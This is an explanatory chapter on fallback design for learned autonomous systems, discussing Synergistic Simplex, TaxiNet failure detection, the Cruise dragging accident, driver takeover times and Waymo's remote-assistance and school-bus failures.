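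They draw the driving software as a graph with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. A fault can travel along an arrow with some probability. The graph must have no loops, and every path must end at the same final function, such as the planner. Whether the safety layer may use a learned output depends on how that output is connected to the learned obstacle detector:

| Learned output | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
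|---|---|---|
| Independent: no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector | Lane boundaries | Yes |
| Upstream: the obstacle detector depends on it | A preprocessed image | No, because one fault could disable both the detector and the safety layer |
| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | A planned path | Not yet, because it would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

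The main theorem states that using an independent output preserves the guarantee of Perception Simplex:

P(planner fails | lane detector correct, obstacle detector faulty) = 0

The guarantee requires the lane detector to be correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that this asks for nothing new, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, just as a car with faulty brakes is. But the two designs differ when both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the planner, f₂ that an obstacle fault does, and f₃ that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The probability that the planner fails is then:

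| Design | Probability of failure | With all three at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 62.5% |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 75% |

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk in return for fewer needless stops. How much the risk matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. The graph may be misleading about this because it counts two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same camera. In the tests, a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, detected both the lanes and the obstacles. Low sun could plausibly make it misplace a lane boundary and miss a parked car in the same image.

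The safety layer uses the lane boundaries to divide the road into three zones. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything farther out. If the safety layer rejects an action, it can also send the learned planner the location of the obstacle and request a new plan. It uses the new plan only if that plan passes the same check, and brakes otherwise. A second theorem shows that the resulting action is always safe if the check never approves an unsafe action and the car starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe.

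Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation, in clear daylight without traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design made ten runs in each of two situations:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed, in 10.5 s on average |
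| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 1 route completed, in 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 7 routes completed, in 15.1 s on average |

Ten runs is a small sample, but a difference between one and seven completed routes is unlikely to be chance. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, lane information made no difference, and both safety layers stopped the car. TransFuser++ cannot accept a request for a new plan, so the researchers tested these requests in another simulator with a different planner. In those tests, the car got past the obstacle and completed 29 of 39 routes. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the braking zone.

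The tests assumed correct lane detection, so the absence of collisions does not show how Synergistic Simplex performs in the case where it is weaker than its predecessor. The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues argue that it still covers motorways with separated directions, because vehicles moving away only increase the distance available for stopping. Neither design offers a guarantee for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, even if the lidar detects the person in every scan.

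## Choosing what the system falls back to

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something better in the time that remains. For the cars in the previous section, that meant braking to a stop. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops on a level crossing or in fast traffic may be in more danger than one that keeps driving.

A system is fail-safe if a failure takes it into a state that stays safe without further control, like a train that brakes to a halt when it loses its signal. It is fail-operational if it keeps doing its full job after a failure, usually because an independent unit takes over. Airliners need fail-operational flight controls because they cannot stop safely in mid-air. In degraded operation, the system carries on with reduced ability, for example at a lower speed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins,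 Paterson and colleagues, 2021) asks developers to show that the system responds acceptably to any erroneous behaviour its monitoring reveals, for example through redundancy or degraded operation.

Road vehicles usually aim for a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. J3016 is not presented as a safety standard.

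A filing to a California regulator by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) describes how its cars responded to malfunctions of increasing severity:

| Degraded state | What the car has lost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing it needs for driving | Works until the end of the day, then goes in for service |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, within tolerance | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns to base |
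| 3 | Enough performance to put safe driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of its main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | All of its main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

States 1 and 2 are degraded operation, and the other three end in a minimal risk condition. The car's response gets simpler as it loses more capabilities, because stopping in the lane takes little more than working brakes, while to pull over the car must know accurately where the lane, the kerb and everyone nearby are.

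### The time budget

A fallback prevents harm only if it finishes in time:

detection delay + switching delay + duration of the fallback < time to harm

All these times count from the moment the error arises. Suppose a drone's position estimate goes wrong six seconds before the drone would hit a mast. If the monitor takes one second to detect the error, the switch takes half a second and the climb over the mast takes three seconds, the drone has 1.5 seconds to spare. If engineers make the monitor take three seconds instead of one to avoid false alarms, the total is 6.5 seconds and the drone hits the mast. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe also used up time this way.

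Braking is a special case because it postpones the harm while it works. A car that brakes evenly from 15 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop, but it covers only the distance it would have covered in 1.25 seconds at full speed. If the time to harm assumes constant speed, only half the braking time counts. (The switching distance in the previous section is the same budget in metres.)

### An aircraft that steers by camera

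TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A short handwritten formula turns the two estimates into a steering command.

Boeing required an aircraft steered using TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes over 4,000 simulations in which the aircraft started up to 8 metres to one side and up to 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within the limit and had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Dim morning light, the aircraft's own shadow and a crossing runway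 all caused errors in the network's estimates. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of those estimates, the aircraft succeeded every time. The steering formula was therefore adequate, and a fallback only had to supply better estimates or make bad ones less dangerous.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tried both approaches. They first worked out which starting states end off the runway. On one runway, where the edge is 10 metres from the centreline, the calculation for a starting state x is

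V(x) = smallest value of 10 − |p(t)| over the next 10 seconds

where p(t) is the aircraft's distance from the centreline after t seconds under TaxiNet's control. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway. Simulating a million starting states one by one would have taken about 70 days, so Chakraborty and colleagues trained another neural network to estimate V, which took about 15 hours including the rendering of the pictures. The resulting set of unsafe states is an approximation without a proof.

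They then rendered the camera picture for many states, labelled each picture by whether its state was in the unsafe set, and trained an image classifier on the labels. This failure detector learned to recognise pictures from states that lead off the runway, whether or not TaxiNet's estimate is accurate at that moment. In some states TaxiNet made large errors that the steering later corrected, while in others small errors built up until the aircraft left the runway. An ensemble of five networks did poorly as a detector because in some unsafe states all five gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

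Chakraborty and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction on unsafe pictures only, so the guarantee limits missed failures instead of false alarms. They aimed to catch 99.5% of unsafe pictures. The guarantee did not strictly apply to their tests, which used evening pictures and two new runways, while the training and calibration pictures came from mornings and nights on three runways. Even so, the detector caught 99.2% of unsafe pictures on average, compared with 98.0% at an ordinary threshold. Its accuracy on all pictures fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. At San Francisco's airport, one of the new runways, it caught 99.9% of unsafe pictures but classified only about 71% of all pictures correctly, so it would often have triggered the fallback unnecessarily.

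Some of the failures the detector missed lay near the edge of the unsafe set, where two almost identical pictures can lead to different outcomes. Others came from yellow lines on a test runway, which caused errors in TaxiNet and were absent from the detector's training pictures. A fallback can't help with failures the detector misses, because nothing triggers it.

### Another sensor, or a lower speed

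One fallback replaced TaxiNet's estimates with readings from another position sensor, such as satellite navigation, whenever the detector raised an alarm. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated this sensor by adding random errors to the true values, with a standard deviation of one metre for position and one degree for heading. They report a clear reduction in the unsafe set but give no figure. This fallback is fail-operational, since the aircraft keeps taxiing normally. It works only if the other sensor does not fail along with the camera, which they assumed in the simulation.

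The other fallback lowered the aircraft's speed, normally 5 m/s, by 0.01 m/s for each picture the detector flagged. This reduced the share of starting states from which the aircraft ends up off the runway by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%.

The time budget helps explain why. The combined system could process 25 pictures a second, so continuous alarms slow the aircraft by 0.25 m/s every second. At that rate, it needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and heads for the edge at 30 degrees would leave the runway after 4 seconds at full speed and after about 4.5 seconds with the fallback. If it kept its heading, slowing alone would keep it on the runway only at angles below about 11.5 degrees. At larger angles, TaxiNet has to recover and steer the aircraft back.

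The simulation may also make this fallback look better than it is. Its equations let the aircraft turn equally fast at any speed, so slowing down tightens its turns, but a real aircraft with its nosewheel held at a given angle follows roughly the same curve at any low speed. And if Chakraborty and colleagues kept the ten-second limit, some of the aircraft counted as staying on the runway may have left it later. Harder braking would be an obvious improvement, but with this detector's false alarms it would also cause many needless stops.

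### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crossing on the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and fled.

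Cruise commissioned two reports, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman, who combined their timelines, advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible. The main events were:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crossing |
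| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
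| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented the impact only if the software had commanded it at least 0.78 seconds beforehand. The woman landed in the lane at that moment, so a system that waited for her to appear there had no time left to detect her, and the software took 0.53 seconds to do so. Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This seems to conflict with its own calculation, since that collision came 2.1 seconds before the last useful moment to brake.

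The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the car's own route. Koopman also criticises it for accelerating the car from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing the car's lane, on the prediction that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. Hawkins and colleagues had suggested bridging short gaps in detection by relying on the fact that people do not vanish. With that method, the software might have continued to account for a person nearby, though it would not have predicted where she would land.

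The pedestrian's injuries from being dragged resulted from the choice of fallback. After a collision, the software either kept the car still or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, where and how hard. It treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect this choice. But the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car, because just before the impact the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg. It therefore pulled over, whereas it would have kept the car still if it had recognized a frontal impact.

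Even then, the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the spot where the car had stopped. If either the software's estimate of her position or the map had been right, the car would presumably have stayed still.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped dragging her because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres) without that check. The check did not need to recognise a person, but it did not stop the car until seven seconds after the car had started to pull over.

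Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. As in Tempe, the components worked as their designers intended, so a monitor for malfunctions had none to detect until the wheel slipped.

Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles and stated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that an update would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the accident happened, although one accident is weak evidence about a rate. Cruise's early reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office later announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*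 that the company would pay $500,000. NHTSA closed its inquiry in *ODI Resume* (2025), after Cruise had gone out of business.

### What each fallback has to know

Staying still would have been right wherever the woman was, but pulling over was right only if the software correctly located her, which it had to do moments after losing track of her. A fallback is safe by design if its safety depends on simple conditions that engineers can establish beforehand. Other fallbacks are safe only if perception is right, and they are least reliable when a perception error triggers them.

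| Fallback | What has to be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|
| Stay still after a collision | The brakes hold, and other traffic can avoid the car |
| Brake in the lane | The brakes and tyres grip, and vehicles behind can stop |
| Pull over | The car knows the lane edge, the free space and the position of everyone nearby, including underneath |
| Slow the taxiing aircraft | No other aircraft needs the runway, and there is room to stop or steer back |
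| Switch to another position sensor | That sensor is accurate and does not fail together with the camera |

Even staying still is not always a safe fallback. For example, a car that has stopped on a railway line after a collision would have to move. Engineers can limit such exceptions to places they can mark on a map in advance, although the mislabelled lane edge shows that maps need checking too.

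Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has established the position of every vulnerable road user, and that it should briefly wait for remote staff. After a collision involving a Cruise car, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. When rescuers arrived, they asked the staff to keep the car where it was.

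### Returning to normal operation

TaxiNet regains full control as soon as the detector accepts one picture. A detector that catches 99.5% of unsafe pictures accepts one in 200 of them, or one every eight seconds on average at 25 pictures a second. Requiring several acceptable pictures in a row would help only a little, because the detector tends to repeat its mistakes on successive pictures. If it wrongly accepts one picture of yellow lines, it will probably keep accepting such pictures for as long as the lines are in view.

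Cruise's degraded states were latched, so a car stayed in them until someone intervened. In state 2, a car could finish its trip but got no new ones until a technician had fixed the problem, and from state 3 onwards a crew had to collect it. Latching is safer when the cause may still be present, but it would be excessive for a passing shadow on a runway. An automatic return to normal operation is easier to justify if an independent measurement shows that the aircraft is back near the centreline, because the absence of an alarm may only mean that the detector has missed something.

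### When many vehicles fall back at once

One stopped robotaxi is a nuisance, but a hundred can block ambulances. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, and each stops for 20 minutes once in every 500 hours of driving. If they stop independently, an average of only a third of a car is stopped in the road at any time. If a shared cause stops 200 of them together and ten crews each need half an hour per car, clearing them all takes ten hours. A city-wide power outage can be such a cause, as happened in San Francisco. Testing one car at a time will not reveal the problem, because each car behaves as it should.

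Pressure to keep roads clear can also lead designers to choose a fallback that is more dangerous for people near the car. San Francisco had repeatedly criticised Cruise for cars that blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the decision to pull over so quickly. Collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, so requiring cars to wait after each one would add very little to congestion. A fleet that stops whenever a traffic light is dark is much more likely to cause congestion, because a single power cut can darken hundreds of lights.

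## Handing the decision to a person

A system can also fall back on a person. Engineers arrange this in three ways, and it matters a lot who has to notice the problem.

A supervisor watches the system constantly and must spot errors unprompted. The employee in the Uber test car in Tempe had this job, and so does anyone driving a car with Level 2 automation, SAE's term for a system that steers and brakes while the driver stays responsible. A takeover operator (Level 3) may watch a film until the system requests help, and then has to drive. A remote assistant answers a question from an office while the software keeps driving.

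The robotaxi company Waymo uses remote assistants to advise the software in its cars. It classifies the cars as Level 4, meaning they should be able to reach a safe stop without human help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not continuously monitor any car, and the software can reject their advice.

| Arrangement | Who or what has to detect the problem | What the person does | What happens in the meantime |
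|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The person | Takes control | The system carries on with its error |
| Takeover operator | The system | Takes control | The system drives on for a limited time |
| Remote assistant | The system | Answers a question | The car usually waits |

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the system's own decision is wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision, and c the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and the delay to passengers and traffic. Asking pays when

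p · C > c

Suppose a wrong decision at a junction costs $10,000 on average and asking a person costs $2. If the system would be wrong once in 1,000 decisions, its expected loss per decision is $10, so it should ask. If its error rate is below one in 5,000, it should decide by itself.

The rule assumes that the person is always right. If the person answers wrongly with probability q, and a wrong answer costs as much as a wrong decision by the system, the condition becomes

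(p − q) · C > c

If one answer in 2,000 is wrong, asking the person still saves $5, more than the $2 it costs. Asking saves nothing if the person is wrong as often as the system.

The system has to estimate p, the probability that its output is wrong. Suppose a network is wrong once in 100 times on a certain kind of picture, but its confidence implies one error in 100,000. If an error costs $10,000, the system calculates an expected loss of 10 cents when it is really $100, so it never asks a person. The rule therefore needs calibrated uncertainty, which learned components often lack.

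The first safety concern about remote assistance in Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* is whether the vehicle will ask for help when it needs it. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, misjudged its collision and did not wait for remote staff. When the system detects no uncertainty in a wrong output, only a supervisor can catch the error, and that depends on the supervisor paying attention.

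### Attention and takeover time

People are less attentive when they are rarely needed. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The display showed speed, altitude, heading and flap position, all fluctuating slightly. Occasionally the autopilot changed one of them markedly for three seconds, and the volunteers had to judge whether the change followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds.

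The volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits and visually explored the display less. In about 10% of trials they didn't respond. The sample was small, with twelve people aged 24 to 31, but the experiment may well understate the problem, because its longest wait was about a minute and a half and the supervisor of a good automated system may wait for days. Eye movements predicted the volunteers' reaction times better than chance, so a system could perhaps monitor its supervisor too.

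A takeover operator doesn't have to watch the road but needs time to get back into the task. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds in an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, it averaged 1.14 seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

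Some of this spread comes from the urgency of the situation and from what the driver was doing beforehand. Results can also differ substantially between simulators and real cars. Within a study, most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so the average is a poor guide for design. If five drivers need 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 and 6.0 seconds, their average is 2.72 seconds, but a car that allows that long leaves the fifth driver more than three seconds short. The other four have only begun to steer or brake by then, and may still have to avoid an obstacle.

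Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse again when the request comes far too early, and according to one study they cite, drivers may mistake such a request for a false alarm. The researchers propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, but they acknowledge that the idea needs more research.

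Some cars on the road give the driver almost no time to take over. In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars requested a takeover an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lanes. A driver who relied on those requests would nearly always be too late, so in practice the driver has to supervise the car throughout.

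A takeover request also needs a fallback in case nobody responds. The simulator in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let people recline and sometimes sleep. When the system needed them to take over, it raised the backrest, sounded a warning and announced that it would switch off in 30 seconds, after which the simulated car came to a standstill.

### The school bus in Austin

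A remote assistant usually has more time, because the car can wait for the answer. The answer can still be wrong, as it was in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The fullest account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of an undivided road to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

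The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, a fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, the Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

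Other drivers also broke the law, but that does little to excuse the error. The Waymo car had already stopped, as the law required, and its uncertainty estimate had worked, in that it prompted a question about the right thing. The car would have committed no violation if it had stayed there, but the wrong answer led it to drive on.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven American companies, raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a U.S. driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the main reason. Waymo requires its assistants in the United States to hold a U.S. licence, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay to its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms stayed out for much longer.

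All seven companies had assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard can work when the advice contradicts something the car detects clearly, such as a person directly ahead. It is much weaker when the advice resolves something the software was unsure about, because the software then has little basis for overruling the assistant.

A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it could have sent the car into a child crossing the road instead of keeping it waiting a little longer. A designer could therefore require a second assistant to confirm any answer that allows the car to move past a possible school bus, although the same picture may mislead both assistants.

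Before the Austin incident, Koopman had already rejected the distinction between advice and control. Koopman's test is whether a remote worker's decision can hurt someone, even if the worker isn't steering the car. In January 2024, a Waymo car had run a red light because of a remote operator's incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible when its car accepts bad advice.

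Waymo says that its software does the driving and that the assistants only supply information. Two months before the Austin incident, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had completed an independent audit of the remote assistance programme. Education Week (2026) quotes a statement by Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, that there had been no collisions with the Austin buses and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman disputes the comparison in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, with a rough estimate that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times the human rate. The violations, and the recall they led to, involved more than remote assistance.

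### The power outage in San Francisco

Waymo's remote assistants could not answer its cars fast enough during a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes first asks an assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply.

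Waymo (2026) set out the course of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals are dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to call some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down |
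| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Together these stops lasted at least 53 hours. Some press and city accounts mistakenly give the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, though one car could stop several times. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

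Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The failure came from requests arriving faster than people could answer them, not from an inability to cross dark junctions. Each unanswered request left a car standing, sometimes in the middle of a junction.

The effects spread beyond Waymo's passengers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that, from July 2026, a state law would require such lines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

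Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo suspended it almost an hour after the surge in requests, according to the company's own times. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, says in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road.

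Waymo replied that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions and that it had worked closely with the city throughout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company first withheld the number of stops from the regulator as a trade secret. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later and argued in the same filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's new rules to address. At a city hearing in March, its representatives apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication.

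### Why averages mislead

A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly such a queue can form. The average number of assistants busy at any moment is

people busy = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If each of 800 cars makes one request per hour and each request takes 30 seconds, an average of 800 × 1/120, or about 7 people, are busy at any time. If the cars run into difficulties independently, the number needed has a standard deviation of about 2.6, and 15 people on duty would be enough more than 99% of the time. Larger fleets need proportionally less reserve because independent fluctuations partly cancel out. For 8,000 cars, the average is 67 and a staff of about 90 would be enough.

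During a power cut, requests from different cars are no longer independent. If each of the 800 cars meets dark signals and sends ten requests per hour of driving, answering them would take about 67 people. The 15 people on duty can answer 30 requests a minute, but 133 arrive, so about 100 cars are left waiting after the first minute. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, about 620 of the 800 cars are stopped, and each waits about 20 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

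Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures because all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their cars request help. Waymo did disclose that in February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. At the higher rate in the example, 800 cars in one city would occupy nearly all of them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, which would require about 105 assistants at the February ratio. Waymo told the city hearing that it can bring in more assistants when demand rises, but it gave no figures, and extra assistants help only if they are available within minutes.

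The cost rule is also misleading if c is constant. A question that normally takes a few seconds to answer may take 20 minutes in a blocked junction during an outage, and each new request lengthens everyone else's wait. A car that accounts for the length of the queue would ask less often as the queue grows, and would instead cross more dark junctions without asking or avoid them.

One advantage of a shared cause is that the questions are much alike. Once a person establishes that the power is out across a district, hundreds of cars can use the answer. Waymo's main repair now lets staff mark a region as blacked out, so that cars at dark signals there no longer have to contact an assistant, as its product director, Chinmay Jain, explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about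 dark signals suddenly increase. Skipping the confirmations removes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution early in its deployment.

The repair covers power cuts, but an earthquake could raise many different questions at once or cut the mobile network. The legal scholar Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that without wireless communication the cars could not have received any help, however many assistants were on duty. Smith also says that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for an answer, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3. To justify the higher level, the car would have to keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while it waits.

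## Errors found only in service, and their repair

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. They slowed or stopped, then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. School buses are common in the cars' operational design domain, and the driving software can make a wrong decision with low estimated uncertainty. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs or uncertain outputs would therefore probably not have raised an alarm. Errors like this are found only by comparing what the cars did with what they should have done.

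### Counting breaches before they do harm

A company can make that comparison with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and tests one claim in the company's argument that its system is safe. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody got hurt.

Suppose a company claims that its cars come within one metre of a pedestrian at most once per million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so a fleet of that size should average at most two breaches a week. If the claim were true, eight or more breaches would occur in only about one week in 900, so engineers who saw that many would have to find out what had changed. Collisions with pedestrians are much rarer, so engineers would take far longer to detect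 the problem by counting them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend indicators like the breach count as a systematic way to find the precursors of serious failures.

An indicator depends on accurate measurements. If the car's own software measures the distance to pedestrians, anyone it fails to detect will be missing from the measurements. Engineers can reduce this problem by reanalysing the recorded sensor data later, with slower and better software or human reviewers. They also have to anticipate a problem to define an indicator for it.

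Incident reports and outside observers can reveal errors that a company has no indicator for. Cameras on school buses recorded the violations in Austin, but in Atlanta, as Koopman points out, someone had to see a car commit one. The number of known violations in a city therefore depends partly on how closely people or cameras observe the cars.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. A local television station aired a video, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA knew of only this one incident but considered earlier ones likely, given how many miles the fleet had driven.

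The Austin school district soon reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 violations occurred after Waymo had assured the district that a software update would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

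Waymo filed a recall on 10 December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this before. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failure" for such cases, in which components that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated.

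Waymo's own monitoring also detected the problem. In October, its engineers were investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with extended stop arms, and they found the cause that month. That rate amounts to a safety performance indicator. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. The recall came three weeks later and took no cars off the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

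The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo completed the update. The total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. But if it includes the 14 Austin violations that preceded Waymo's assurance, at least 15 probably followed the update.

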